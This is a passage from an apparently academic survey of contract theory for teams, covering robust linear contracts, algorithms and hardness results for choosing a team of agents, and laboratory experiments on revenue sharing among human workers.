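4. The surplus in that equilibrium is the reward minus the costs. The potential is no larger than this, because dividing a cost by a share of 1 or less never makes it smaller. The surplus is therefore at least *U*.

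Suppose Omar and Paul, the piano movers, own their firm and split its revenue equally. As before, they succeed with probability 0.75 if both work and 0.25 if only one does, and work costs each of them 0.1. The potential is 0.75 − 0.1/0.5 − 0.1/0.5 = 0.35 if both work, 0.05 if one works, and 0 if neither does. So the partnership guarantees a surplus of 0.35, while the efficient surplus is 0.75 − 0.2 = 0.55.

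The surplus really can fall that far. Suppose each man could use a trolley that takes no effort but makes an accident more likely. The move succeeds with probability 0.56 if one of them uses a trolley and the other lifts by hand, and 0.37 if both use trolleys. Their payoffs, with Omar's first, are:

| | Paul lifts by hand | Paul uses a trolley |
|---|---|---|
| Omar lifts by hand | 0.275 and 0.275 | 0.18 and 0.28 |
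| Omar uses a trolley | 0.28 and 0.18 | 0.185 and 0.185 |

Each man does slightly better with a trolley whichever way the other carries the piano, so both use one and the surplus is 0.37. The same happens if the two probabilities are just above 0.55 and 0.35, so the surplus can be as close to 0.35 as we like. Each trolley saves its user 0.1 and loses the team about 0.2, but the user bears only half of that loss. A mover who worked alone and kept the whole reward would bear all of it, so he would never choose an option that lowered the surplus.

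### Shares in proportion to the square root of cost

The partners can raise the guarantee by choosing their shares well. For a given plan of work, the best shares minimize the sum of *c_i/α_i*. Moving a little of the reward from one partner to another raises the first partner's term and lowers the second's, each at a rate of *c_i/α_i²* for that partner. The sum is smallest when this rate is the same for everyone, so each share should be proportional to the square root of the partner's cost. The sum is then *(Σ√c_i)²*.

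If the movers' costs were 0.04 and 0.16 instead of 0.1 each, their square roots would be 0.2 and 0.4, so the best shares would be one third and two thirds. The sum of *c_i/α_i* would be 0.6² = 0.36 and the guarantee would be 0.39. The sum would be 0.4 with equal shares, and also with shares of 0.2 and 0.8, which are proportional to the costs.

These shares do not depend on marginal contributions, unlike the smallest shares that make known work an equilibrium, because the principal is guarding against an option whose effect on the reward nobody outside the team knows. Dai and Toikka note that how known options affect output still matters for choosing the plan of work.

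If each partner has a known option that costs him nothing, the partnership can guarantee a positive surplus exactly when some known plan satisfies

*f(S)* > (the sum of √*c_i* over the agents in *S*)².

For the original movers, the right-hand side is 0.4, so their success rate of 0.75 is well above the threshold. The principal's best team of substitutes and a team of complements with secret bonuses both had to meet almost the same condition. Here the condition applies to every team, whether its members are substitutes, complements or a mixture.

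The threshold rises quickly with the size of the team. If *n* partners divide a fixed total cost equally, the threshold is *n* times that cost. For the ten people who could search hotel rooms for a ring at a cost of 0.01 each, the threshold is (10 × 0.1)² = 1, which is also the most they can earn. If all ten hold equal shares, their guaranteed surplus is therefore zero, although their surplus would be 0.9 if they all searched. They can guarantee more by giving a fifth of the ring's value to each of five partners and nothing to the rest. The five would find the ring half the time and their threshold is 0.25, so the guaranteed surplus is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

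If even the least costly known option costs a partner something, such as the cost of turning up, the inequality above, with full costs, still shows whether the team is worth forming. A weaker inequality, which counts only the cost of work above that minimum, shows whether shares can improve on the worst possible result, where everyone turns up and produces nothing.

### A principal who keeps the rest

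When a principal keeps part of the reward, aligning the agents with each other is not enough to protect him. For example, paying every agent a bonus only if revenue reaches a target aligns them, but they would all welcome a gamble that reached the target slightly more often and produced nothing the rest of the time.

Dai and Toikka therefore begin by ruling out contracts that do not align the agents' interests, because the principal could do as well by paying nothing. In the best remaining contracts, nobody is paid after the worst result, and each agent gets a fixed share of the team's total pay. The team then behaves enough like a single agent for Carroll's argument to apply, so total pay should be a fixed fraction of the reward. Each agent's pay is also a fixed fraction of the reward, so a linear contract gives the best guarantee.

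Let *β* be the fraction of the reward that goes to the team, and *E* the expected reward from the known plan. If the agents divide their fraction in proportion to the square roots of their costs, the principal's guarantee is

(1 − *β*) × (*E* − *C*/*β*), where *C* is the square of the sum of the √*c_i*.

This is the guarantee for a single agent whose cost is *C*. The best fraction is √(*C/E*), which guarantees the principal the square of √*E* minus the sum of the √*c_i*. The guarantee is positive under the same condition as for partners. If the movers work for a firm that keeps part of the reward, *E* is 0.75 and *C* is 0.4:

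| Fraction paid to the movers | Lowest success rate the firm can expect | Guarantee | Payoff if both work as expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.083 | 0.033 | 0.30 |
| 0.73 | 0.202 | 0.055 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.15 |
| 0.9 | 0.306 | 0.031 | 0.08 |

A firm that knew all the movers' options would give each a 0.2 share of output and earn 0.45. A firm that wants the highest guaranteed profit gives each a share of about 0.365 and can be sure of only 0.055. If one strong mover could do the whole job at a cost of 0.2, the firm could be sure of 0.175. Dividing the same work between two people therefore reduces the firm's guarantee by more than two thirds.

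Unknown options also reduce the number of people worth hiring. When the owner of the lost ring knew all the searchers' options, she hired five at 0.1 each and kept an expected 0.25. When she doesn't know them all, she gets the best guarantee, about 0.06, by hiring only three and promising each about 0.18.

As with a single agent, the principal can guarantee a higher payoff by drawing the shares at random, provided the agents' options are settled before the draw. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024) keeps the agents' shares in fixed proportions and randomizes their total. For the movers, its formula gives a guarantee of about 0.126, more than twice the 0.055 from a fixed fraction. The total never exceeds about 0.83.

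### What if the team settles on a bad equilibrium?

All these guarantees assume that the agents play the equilibrium that is best for the principal or, in a partnership, the one with the largest surplus. Even when the movers have only the options the principal knows, both shirking is an equilibrium at shares of 0.365. Raising each share to just over 0.4 would remove that equilibrium and reduce the guarantee only from 0.055 to about 0.05 (see the table).

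However, hidden options can create bad equilibria that no choice of shares removes. Suppose Omar and Paul could each lock the front door and throw away the key without any effort. If both plan to do so, neither can get the piano delivered by changing only his own plan, so this is an equilibrium whatever their shares are, and it produces nothing. No contract can therefore guarantee the principal anything in every equilibrium. Dai and Toikka say that essentially the same results hold if the principal fears the worst equilibrium but ignores any equilibrium that is worse for every agent than some other one. Omar and Paul would both rather deliver the piano and be paid, so the principal could ignore the equilibrium in which they lock the door.

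Assuming the best equilibrium also favors schemes in which the agents report their options to the principal. Since the agents know all the options, the principal could ask each of them for a full list and pay nobody if the lists differ. If everyone else reports the truth, an agent gains nothing by lying. The principal could then write the contract he would have written with full knowledge, which guarantees at least as much as any contract written in ignorance. Dai and Toikka exclude such schemes by letting pay depend only on results, because they want one contract that works unchanged in many situations. They suspect that the scheme would fail if the principal also had to guard against bad equilibria, but leave the question open.

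Walton and Carroll (2022), in *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*, asked what makes linear contracts optimal in this kind of model, whether the principal deals with one agent or a whole organisation. They found that two properties are enough:

- **Richness.** If the organisation might respond to a contract with some distribution of results, it might also respond with any other that has the same average output and pays it at least as much.
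- **Responsiveness.** Suppose a new contract pays at least as much as the old one for every distribution the organisation might have chosen, and no more for one that it would have rejected. It then still rejects that one.

Richness lets the organisation exploit any nonlinearity in a contract. Responsiveness ensures that it does not start choosing worse results when the principal makes the contract linear. Walton and Carroll also proved a converse. Leaving aside contracts that could never be optimal, if responsiveness fails, there is some way the principal might value the results for which linear contracts are not optimal.

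Their *Supplement to "A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models"* (2022) applies this to a simplified version of Dai and Toikka's team, in which the agents split their total pay equally and play the equilibrium that gives them the most in total. One number, a lower bound on the agents' total pay, then determines which distributions of results the hidden options can produce. If the firm gives the movers 0.73 of the reward, the possible distributions are exactly those that pay them more than about 0.148 in total. Both properties follow, so a linear contract is again best.

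The supplement also covers a principal who pays a supervisor, who hires one agent to make a component and another to turn it into a finished product. The supervisor knows all the agents' options and can tell them which equilibrium to play. Here too, for any contract the principal might offer the supervisor, paying the supervisor some fixed fraction of the output guarantees the principal at least as much.

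### Agents who cannot affect each other's work

Dai and Toikka acknowledge that not all real teams use linear contracts. They regard robustness as one of several influences on pay, and suggest that a principal who can rule out some games may have more freedom. Sabotage is the obvious thing to rule out. Kambhampati (2024), in *Robust performance evaluation of independent agents*, studied a principal who sees each agent's output and knows that no agent can affect another's output.

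Suppose two sales representatives work in different cities, and each can work at a cost of 0.25 and make a sale worth 1 with certainty. With separate commissions, the firm faces Carroll's problem for each representative. The best commission is 0.5, and in the worst case each representative can take a free shortcut and still make a sale just over half the time. The firm is therefore guaranteed an expected profit of at least 0.25 from each, whereas separate commissions guaranteed nothing when sabotage was possible.

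Shares in the team's output are worse than separate commissions here. A representative who gets half of the total has the same reason to work as one who gets half of his own sales, because he cannot influence the rest. But if two representatives each got half of the total, the firm would give away everything it earned. Kambhampati (2024), in *Robust Performance Evaluation of Independent and Identical Agents*, used this argument to show that no contract that adds a fixed fraction of one agent's output to another's pay can beat separate commissions.

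A different kind of link does help. Suppose the firm pays each representative 0.5 only if both make a sale. A representative whose colleague is sure to succeed has the same incentive to work as under an individual commission of 0.5. If both take a shortcut that requires no effort and works half the time, each gets paid only a quarter of the time. The firm then keeps an average of 0.375 from each, compared with 0.25 under the individual commission.

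But this contract also makes a representative less willing to work when he expects his colleague to do less. Suppose there are two hidden options. One costs 0.125 and makes a sale just over three quarters of the time, and the other is free and makes one just over five twelfths of the time. A representative prefers the first option if his colleague works, and the free one if his colleague chooses the first. Both therefore end up choosing the free option, and each makes a sale less than half the time. With more and more intermediate options, each costing slightly less than the last, the success rate can fall to zero, so a bonus that depends entirely on joint success guarantees nothing.

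The firm does better with a weaker link between a representative's pay and his colleague's sales. Suppose it pays a representative 0.25 for a sale and another 0.25 if his colleague makes one too. Kambhampati's formula gives a minimum success rate of about 0.41. At that rate the firm keeps about 0.268 from each representative, compared with 0.25 under the best separate commissions. The firm gains because it pays less when both representatives are producing little, which is the case it fears.

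Kambhampati proved that, for any number of independent agents, some contract that pays each agent a fraction of his own output, with the fraction rising with the average output of the others, beats separate commissions. This holds even if the agents' costs and options differ. For two identical agents who can each only succeed or fail, he showed that every best contract that treats them alike pays more for a success when the colleague also succeeds. Tournaments do no better than separate commissions in that setting. They pay more to an agent who is the only one to succeed, which is more likely when both shirk, so the firm pays more for a success when it is getting less work.

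These results conflict with a principle from Holmström's work, which says that an agent's pay should depend only on results that carry information about his own effort. Under that principle, a salesperson's pay should not depend on a colleague's sales in another city. Yet many firms pay people for their colleagues' results. Kambhampati cites a study by Rees, Zax and Herries of 3,795 salespeople in one company who worked alone. For 3,287 of them, performance pay put a weight of 0.7 on their own sales and 0.3 on their group's. The company may have wanted protection against shortcuts, but Kambhampati notes that peer pressure and concern for colleagues may also have played a part. We also can't tell from his model whether the company's formula is the best one, because nobody has yet worked out the best contract for independent agents whose output can take more than two values.

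## How can a principal find a good team?

A principal who knows every agent's cost and what every team would achieve still has to decide whom to hire. She can form 2ⁿ teams from *n* agents, counting the empty one. Ten agents give 1,024 possible teams, and a hundred give about 10³⁰, too many to check one by one.

The reward function is a poor guide to choosing a team, because the principal's payoff *g(S)* can fall while the reward rises. This happened when the author added a second proofreader.

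Adding agents one at a time as long as the payoff rises can also miss the best team. Suppose a ring worth 1 is equally likely to be on any of a hotel's ten floors, and each floor has a porter who can search it. A search costs a porter 0.0025 on the five lower floors and 0.01 on the five upper floors. The night manager could search all five lower floors at a cost of 0.15.

The best single agent is the manager, who needs a share of 0.3 and leaves the owner a payoff of 0.35. Adding an upper porter, who needs 0.1, raises her payoff to 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A second upper porter would lower it to 0.35, and a lower porter would add nothing, because the manager has already searched his floor. Dropping either agent would also lower her payoff, so she stops at 0.36. But hiring the five lower porters and two upper ones instead would take shares totaling 0.325 and leave her 0.675 × 0.7 ≈ 0.47.

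### Asking about teams

Writing down the reward of every team would take as long as checking every team. Computer scientists therefore ask how well a principal can do with a limited number of questions about the reward function. They use two kinds:

- In a **value query**, the principal picks a team and learns its expected reward.
- In a **demand query**, she puts a price on each agent and learns which team has the largest reward minus prices.

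The prices in a demand query are hypothetical. If each agent's price equals his cost, the query returns the team a principal would choose if she could observe effort. In the hotel, that team is all ten porters, whose shares add up to 0.625 and leave the owner 0.375. She would hire too many people, because these prices leave out the agents' rents.

Feldman notes that a principal can replace any value query with a modest number of demand queries, but usually can't replace a demand query with a modest number of value queries. One exception is when the agents are gross substitutes, meaning that raising one agent's price never makes the principal drop another. She can then answer a demand query by starting with nobody and repeatedly adding the agent whose contribution exceeds his price by the most.

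The hotel does not have this property. Suppose the price is 0.02 for each lower porter and 0.16 for the manager. The principal then prefers the five porters for the lower floors, because they yield 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 net of their prices, while the manager yields 0.34. If one porter's price rose above 0.1, the other four would yield only 0.32, and the principal would replace all five with the manager.

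### Projects that need every subtask, or only one

In their 2006 paper, Babaioff and colleagues proved that a principal who can only make value queries cannot always find the best team in time that grows polynomially with the number of agents. They then studied projects with a short description, in which each agent has a subtask and a simple rule determines whether the project succeeds.

If every subtask must succeed, a fast algorithm finds the best team. *Computing an Optimal Contract in Simple Technologies* focuses on this case and its opposite, where one success is enough. Yuval Emek and Michal Feldman proved in 2012 that the second case is NP-hard when the agents differ, so a fast algorithm for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody has found one. They also gave a fast algorithm that comes within any chosen percentage of the best payoff.

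Communication networks combine the two cases, because a packet needs every link on a route to work but needs only one such route. Babaioff and colleagues showed that finding the best set of links to pay in such a network is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of an NP problem, which computer scientists believe is harder than finding one. They also constructed projects in which the best team changes exponentially many times as the project's value rises.

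### Prices that pick out a team

Dütting and colleagues gave the first algorithm that works whenever agents are substitutes and guarantees a constant-factor approximation, meaning a fixed fraction of the best payoff however many agents there are. To see the idea, suppose the principal knows the reward *f(S\*)* of the best team *S\**, but not its members, and that no single agent accounts for much of that reward. Let *m_i* be agent *i*'s marginal contribution to the team being considered.

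1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz bound on affordable teams from earlier, the square roots of the best team's costs add up to at most √*f(S\*)*.
2. Give each agent the price *p_i* = ½√(*c_i f(S\*)*). By step 1, the prices of the best team add up to at most half of *f(S\*)*.
3. Make a demand query at these prices, and call the answer *T*. Its reward minus prices is at least as large as that of *S\**, so *f(T)* is at least half of *f(S\*)*.
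4. Each member of *T* adds at least his price to the reward. Otherwise dropping him would give a better answer to the query.
5. Remove members of *T* one at a time until the reward is down to about an eighth of *f(S\*)*, and call the remaining team *U*. With substitutes, the contributions of those who stay can only rise.
6. Each member of *U* needs a share of *c_i*/*m_i*. Since *m_i* is at least *p_i*, this share is at most *m_i* × *c_i*/*p_i²*, which equals 4*m_i*/*f(S\*)*. The contributions add up to at most *f(U)*, so the shares add up to at most 4*f(U)*/*f(S\*)*, which is at most one half after the trimming.

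The principal keeps at least half of *f(U)*, or about a sixteenth of *f(S\*)*, and the best payoff cannot exceed *f(S\*)*.

The square root in the price comes from step 6, which needs *c_i*/*p_i²* to be the same for every agent, so each price must be proportional to the square root of the cost. Step 6 also shows why the principal has to trim *T*. If *T* produces much more than the best team, its agents' shares can use up the whole reward. In the earlier example of ten searchers whose searches cost 0.01 each, the best team has five members and a reward of 0.5. Each searcher's price is about 0.035 and each adds 0.1, so the demand query returns all ten, and their shares add up to 1.

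### The algorithm in the hotel

In the hotel with the manager, *f(S\*)* is 0.7. The price is about 0.021 for a lower porter, 0.042 for an upper porter and 0.162 for the manager. The five lower porters leave 0.5 − 0.105 = 0.395 after prices and the manager leaves 0.338, so the query picks the porters. Each upper porter also adds more than his price, so *T* consists of all ten porters. If the owner removes upper porters first, her payoff changes as follows:

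| Porters left | Reward | Sum of shares | Owner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.525 | 0.428 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.425 | 0.460 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.325 | 0.473 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.225 | 0.465 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.438 |

The prices keep the owner from hiring the manager, and the best team appears at some point as she removes agents. But the proof requires her to keep removing them until almost nobody is left, because it has to cover the worst case, in which each agent adds barely more than his price. Here the porters add more than twice their prices. If the owner calculates her payoff after each removal, she can keep the best team she has seen, and the guarantee still holds.

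### Dropping the assumptions

The principal does not know *f(S\*)*, but she can try a range of guesses, each twice the last, and keep the best team that results. The highest guess she needs is about *n* times the lowest, so 12 guesses are enough for 1,000 agents.

Dütting and colleagues call an agent light if he would need at most half the reward to work alone. The best team contains at most one agent who is not light, because two would need more than the whole reward between them. That team's payoff is at most the reward from its light members plus the best payoff from any single agent. The algorithm therefore runs the steps above on the light agents only, works out the payoff from each agent alone, and chooses the better of the light team and the best single agent.

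The argument also covers XOS functions, where a team follows whichever of several plans suits it best, but the trimming takes more care because the contributions of the remaining agents can fall when others leave. In the earlier example with 100 agents, where one worker produces 0.02 and *k* workers produce 0.01 × *k* for *k* ≥ 2, each member of a team of three adds 0.01, but neither member of a team of two adds anything. At each step, Dütting and colleagues remove the agent whose contribution has shrunk most relative to what it was in *T*. Consider a stretch of removals over which the reward halves. The contributions of the departing agents, each measured when he leaves, add up to half of the reward at the start of the stretch, while their original contributions add up to at most that reward. So at least one of them still had at least half of his original contribution when he left. Since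 his had shrunk the most, everyone else on the team at that moment also had at least half of theirs. The principal keeps the team from that moment.

Because contributions may halve, the reward has to come down to 1/32 of *f(S\*)* instead of an eighth. After all the losses, the principal is guaranteed 1/258 of the best payoff. For substitutes, Feldman and colleagues reduced this factor from 258 to 3.287, which guarantees about 30 per cent of the best payoff. They use prices of √(*c_i x*) and try different values of *x*. The shares then add up to at most *f(U)*/*x*, so the principal keeps at least *f(U)* × (1 − *f(U)*/*x*). This lower bound is largest when she trims the reward *f(U)* to *x*/2, which leaves her at least *x*/4.

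They also take into account the shares that the best team pays out. If these shares are small, the prices can be higher without ruling that team out, and if they are large, the best payoff is much smaller than *f(S\*)*. When no single agent matters much, the calculation guarantees a third of the best payoff, and the worst case occurs when the best team's shares add up to a quarter. A principal who can only make value queries has to approximate the demand sets, and her guarantee falls to about 16 per cent.

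### How close can any algorithm get?

An algorithm is efficient here if its running time and number of queries grow only polynomially with the number of agents. Some of the limits in the last column assume that P ≠ NP. Others hold without that assumption because no small set of queries reveals enough information.

| Reward function | Best known guarantee | What no efficient algorithm can do |
|---|---|---|
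| Additive | Within any chosen percentage of the best payoff | Always find the best team |
| Gross substitutes | A factor of 3.287, with value queries alone | Come arbitrarily close |
| Substitutes (submodular) | 3.287 with demand queries, 6.128 without | Always come within 3 per cent |
| XOS | 258 with demand queries | Reach any constant factor with value queries alone |
| Subadditive | A factor of order √*n* with demand queries | Do better than order √*n* |
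| Complements (supermodular) | None | Reach any constant factor |

The best team is hard to find in the additive case because the principal may need the agents' contributions to add up to an exact number. Suppose each agent's share equals his contribution. A team that produces *w* then leaves the principal *w*(1 − *w*), which is largest when *w* is one half. To find the best team, she has to determine whether some agents' contributions add up to exactly one half, which is a standard NP-hard problem. But a team that comes close is almost as good, since one that produces 0.49 leaves her 0.2499 instead of 0.25.

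With gross substitutes, even a nearly best team can be hard to find. In the proof by Feldman and colleagues, each agent can fill one of several posts, and the team's reward comes from the best assignment of agents to posts. If one agent leaves, others may move to different posts, so his contribution depends on the whole team. Finding a nearly best team is then as hard as approximately solving a standard problem about splitting a network in two. If agents instead belong to separate groups, and only the most valuable working member of each group counts, the principal can again find a team as close to the best as she likes.

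Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger (2023), in *On the (In)approximability of Combinatorial Contracts*, showed that for XOS functions, no efficient algorithm that uses value queries without demand queries can guarantee more than a fraction of order 1/*n*^(1/6) of the best payoff. They hid a small group of good agents, about the cube root of *n*, among the rest, so that value queries reveal almost nothing about who is in the group. They also proved that for substitutes, no efficient algorithm that uses only value queries can guarantee more than 70 per cent of the best payoff unless P equals NP.

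### A team that nobody can find

Dütting and colleagues proved the limit for subadditive functions by hiding a single team. Suppose there are 10,000 agents, each with an effort cost of 0.0002. The reward depends only on how many of them work, with one exception. (Dividing all the figures by 106 would put the rewards on the usual scale from 0 to 1.)

- A team of 1 to 5,000 agents produces 3 plus 0.02 per member, so 5,000 produce 103.
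- A team of 5,001 produces 104, one of 5,002 produces 105, and any larger team produces 106.
- One team of 5,001, chosen at random, produces 105 instead of 104.

In the special team of 5,001, each member adds 2 to the reward and needs a share of 0.0001 to work. The shares add up to about half the reward, and the principal keeps about 52. In any other team of 5,001, each member adds only 1 and needs a share of 0.0002, so the shares use up the whole reward. In teams of 2 to 5,000, each member adds 0.02 and needs a share of 0.01, so the principal cannot afford more than 100 members. Without the special team, she can keep only about 3.

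A value query shows the difference only if the principal asks about exactly the right team, and there are about 10³⁰⁰⁸ candidates. A demand query rules out more teams, but at most 10¹¹⁶, so she has practically no chance of finding the right one with any feasible number of queries.

This reward function is always within 3 per cent of one that has substitutes. Small differences in the reward matter because the shares depend on marginal contributions, which are differences between nearly equal rewards. A principal who estimated every team's reward to within 3 per cent could still miss a payoff 17 times as large as the one she found.

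Ezra and colleagues matched this limit with an algorithm that guarantees a fraction of order 1/√*n* for any subadditive function. The simplest rule, hiring the best single agent, guarantees only 1/*n*.

### Why two agents can already be too many

When agents choose among several tasks, the problem is hard even for small teams. *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* traces this to three separate obstacles. The principal need only consider candidate contracts, which pay the smallest shares that support some combination of tasks as an equilibrium. She may face too many candidates, or be unable to find them, or be unable to tell which equilibrium of a given contract is best for her. Ezra and colleagues found a type of reward function for each obstacle in which the other two are absent, always with only two agents:

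- **Complements** can produce exponentially many candidates. With a single agent, there are never more candidates than tasks. If two agents do have few candidates, a fast algorithm finds the best one.
- **Gross substitutes** can have few candidates that are hard to find. With one agent, a higher share never lowers the reward, so the principal can close in on the candidates by splitting the range of shares again and again. With two agents, she cannot rank shares of 0.3 and 0.2 against shares of 0.2 and 0.3 in this way.
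- **Weighted matroid rank functions**, which include the rule that only the best member of each group counts, have few candidates that are easy to find. Choosing the best equilibrium is the hard part.

For complements, no fast deterministic algorithm can guarantee the principal any fraction of the best payoff, however small, unless P equals NP. Ezra and colleagues proved this by constructing projects in which the principal can earn something exactly when some of a given list of numbers add up to a target. An algorithm with such a guarantee would therefore determine whether any of the numbers add up to the target, which is an NP-hard problem.

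### Agents who turn up one by one

So far the principal has chosen from a full list of candidates. *Online Multi-Agent Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) studies agents who arrive in a fixed order, each available with a known probability. When an agent turns up, the principal must offer him a share at once and cannot change it later. The paper compares the principal with a prophet who knows in advance who will turn up.

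If only the most productive worker counts, the principal can guarantee half of the prophet's payoff. For additive rewards, no policy can guarantee more than four ninths. Dütting and colleagues designed a policy that guarantees a constant fraction whenever the agents are substitutes. It again sets a price for each agent based on the square root of his cost. The principal hires an agent if he would add more than his price to the current team's reward. She stops hiring before the total reward passes a set limit, because she cannot remove agents later.

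Later arrivals may reduce the contributions of agents already hired, so the principal offers each agent twice the share he would need to work at the time. As in the doubling lemma, this limits the loss from shirking to half of the reward the whole hired team could produce.

This works because agents choose their effort after everybody has arrived. If each agent has to decide on arrival, his share must be large enough whatever happens later, and no policy secures a constant fraction. For XOS rewards, no policy secures a constant fraction even when agents decide at the end, although the loss grows so slowly with the number of agents that it would hardly matter in practice. Dütting and colleagues also describe a concurrent model in which the principal can dismiss people before settling the contracts but does not know when arrivals will stop. In that model, she can secure half of the best payoff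 in hindsight if rewards are additive.

### Limited budgets

A start-up may set aside only an eighth of its equity for employees. If agents can only work or shirk, such a budget makes little difference to the algorithms. Earlier work found constant-factor approximations for any budget, whether the principal wants to maximize her own payoff, the reward or the total surplus.

*One Action Too Many* (Feldman, Gal-Tzur and colleagues, 2025) proves for substitutes that the guarantee disappears if one agent gets one extra option. In its construction, a special agent can take a good action or a bad one, and the project is worth almost nothing unless he takes the good one. Paying him enough to do this on his own would exceed the budget. If one particular half of the other agents also work, the bad action becomes less attractive to him, and a share within the budget is enough. The porter in the earlier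 search likewise went upstairs only if the guard searched downstairs. There are exponentially many possible halves, and queries give no useful information about which one is right, so no efficient algorithm guarantees any fraction of the best payoff.

Without a budget, the principal could offer the special agent more, and constant-factor approximations exist again. They also exist under any budget when rewards are gross substitutes, because an agent then never does less if his colleagues do less. When rewards are additive, the principal can get as close to the best payoff as she likes.

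### Several projects

A firm with several projects also has to decide who works on which. Feldman and colleagues report a constant-factor algorithm for this problem when every project has an XOS reward function and each agent either works or shirks. If the firm also wants no agent to envy another's project, the problem cannot be approximated in general, though it is manageable in small markets.

Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi (2026), in *Matching Tasks to Agents*, assign each task to a single agent, whose cost and ability only he knows. With one task, an agent's incentives depend only on his cost divided by his chance of success, which is the smallest share for which he will work. For example, an agent with a cost of 0.1 and a success chance of 0.5 needs a share of 0.2, as does one with a cost of 0.16 and a chance of 0.8. Both rank all offers the same way, but the second is worth more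 to the principal. Because one number captures each agent's incentives, the best mechanism is simple. The principal turns each agent's report into a score that allows for the pay needed to keep agents honest, and gives the task to the agent with the highest score, or to nobody if no score is positive.

With two tasks, there may be no best mechanism. Bollini and colleagues give an example with two agents in which the principal can always gain by making certain assignments rarer and paying more for them, so her payoff approaches a limit but never reaches it. When the number of agents is fixed, an efficient algorithm can still find a mechanism whose payoff is as close to the limit as she wants.

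## Do people and AI agents respond to shares as the theory predicts?

An agent works if his share times his marginal contribution covers his cost. In most firms nobody can measure the contribution or the cost, so it is hard to tell whether a team works more or less than the theory predicts from its shares. Experimenters avoid the problem by setting both numbers themselves. In the usual design, a participant's "effort" is a number he picks. A higher number costs him more money and brings in more for his group.

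### Groups that split their revenue

In *Productivity Under Group Incentives*, Nalbantian and Schotter (1997) recruited 408 undergraduates at New York University, most of whom played in anonymous groups of six. In each round, every member picked an effort *e* between 0 and 100, at a cost of *e²/100*. The group's output was the sum of the six efforts plus a random number between −40 and 40, and each unit of output brought in 1.5. Members then saw the group's output but nobody else's effort. They played 25 rounds under one pay scheme and then 25 under another, in the same groups.

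At effort *e*, an extra unit earns the group 1.5 and costs the member 2*e*/100, so the efficient effort is 75. If the group splits its revenue equally, a member receives only 0.25 when he adds 1.5, so his best choice is an effort of 12.5, whatever the others do.

When groups began with this scheme, average effort fell from 34.86 in the first round to 18.63 in the last. After 25 rounds, members still worked about one and a half times as hard as a self-interested player would, but only a quarter as hard as would have been best for the group. The decline resembles the usual pattern in public goods experiments, in which people choose how much to contribute to something the whole group shares. Contributions typically start at about half the efficient level and fall to about 11 per cent of it.

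### Targets, contests and checks

Nalbantian and Schotter then tried several remedies, including a target contract like Holmström's. The group divided its revenue if output reached 450, and otherwise each member got a very small fixed payment. Everyone working at 75 is an equilibrium, but an unattractive one, because six efforts of 75 produce exactly 450 before luck is added, so the group misses its target about half the time. Each member can then expect only 3.5 after costs, compared with 17.2 when everyone free rides under equal sharing.

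Groups with this target usually gave up after missing it often enough. Nalbantian and Schotter compared them with groups under gainsharing, where the target is the group's own past output. In regressions that control for each group's earlier effort, members of the groups that did not use gainsharing began about 9 points of effort higher and ended about 17 points lower. Target contracts still did much worse than the next scheme when the target was lower or output involved no luck.

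That scheme was a contest between two groups of six, in which the losing group paid the winning group 360, or 60 per member. It produced more on average than any target scheme, and its results varied less from group to group than those of gainsharing or the target of 450. However, participants could only choose their own effort, so they could not sabotage the other group, and sabotage is why Dai and Toikka distrusted tournaments. In the last five rounds, average group output was below 300 under every group scheme, including the contest, while the efficient output was 450.

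The last remedy Nalbantian and Schotter tested dropped group pay. Each worker was promised 112.5 for an effort of at least 75, which cost him 56.25. A computer checked him with probability *p*, and if it caught him below 75, he received only 18.75. A worker who does nothing expects 112.5 − 93.75*p*, and one who complies keeps 56.25 for certain, so workers should comply when *p* is above 0.6. At *p* = 0.7, median effort was at the efficient level. At *p* = 0.3, it was nearly zero among workers who had already faced the stricter regime. Those who started with *p* = 0.3 sometimes worked a little, which the theory does not predict. Only 30 students took part in this test.

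### What a group has been through

Groups that had first shared revenue also worked less under the next scheme than groups that started with that scheme. The more a group had shirked, the lower its effort was when the next scheme began. Groups whose members had ended revenue sharing at an effort below 10 began the next scheme 19 points lower than groups that had ended at 30 to 40.

Experience with a better scheme, however, did not stop a group from shirking once it had to share revenue equally. Nalbantian and Schotter attribute this difference to trust. Under a target, effort is worthwhile only if the others also work, so a member who has watched his group shirk has reason to expect it to shirk again. Under equal sharing, 12.5 is his best choice whatever he expects, so the group's past should not affect it. A group's past thus seems to help determine which equilibrium it plays, and a principal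 who counts on the best one takes a bigger risk with a team that has a record of shirking.

### Real tasks and real workplaces

Picking a number costs a participant money but doesn't cause boredom or fatigue. *Revenue-Sharing Teams with Remote Workers* (Dutcher and Saral, 2024) used an actual chore. In 2012, 135 students at the University of Innsbruck turned strings of six letters into six numbers for eight minutes at a time. Dutcher and Saral randomly assigned 70 of them to a laboratory and let the other 65 work wherever they liked. In the first round, each student worked alone for 8 cents per string. In three later rounds, teams of three received 8 cents per string and split the money equally, so a member earned 2.67 cents for each string they decoded.

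Average output rose when the reward for an extra string was cut by two thirds, though the cut should have reduced effort. Output went from 22.4 strings to 26.3 in the laboratory and from 23.7 to 27.5 among remote workers. Peer pressure cannot explain the increase, because nobody learned what a teammate had done.

Practice explains at least part of it, because the students always worked alone first and had learned the task by the time the team rounds began. When Dutcher and Saral reversed the order with 32 additional remote workers, output was 8 per cent lower in teams than alone (26.7 against 29.1), though the difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.09).

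The chore's cost was probably also very low. The only other thing to do in the laboratory was play tic-tac-toe for no money, and a student who found that about as dull as decoding gave up almost nothing by working. The share formula requires only a share near zero when the cost is near zero, so 2.67 cents may have been enough. Dutcher and Saral point out that experiments do find free riding when participants can earn money by doing something else.

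The effect of teammates' location is harder to fit to the formula. Team output was a simple sum, so a teammate's output had no effect on what a student earned from his own next string. Yet when both teammates were remote, less productive students in the laboratory produced about 4 per cent less, while less productive remote workers produced about 4 per cent more. Students who believed that laboratory workers produced more worked harder with laboratory teammates, although laboratory and remote workers were equally productive. This looks like matching, in which people contribute roughly what they expect others to contribute. But Dutcher and Saral asked about beliefs only after the work, so some students may have fitted their answers to what they had already done.

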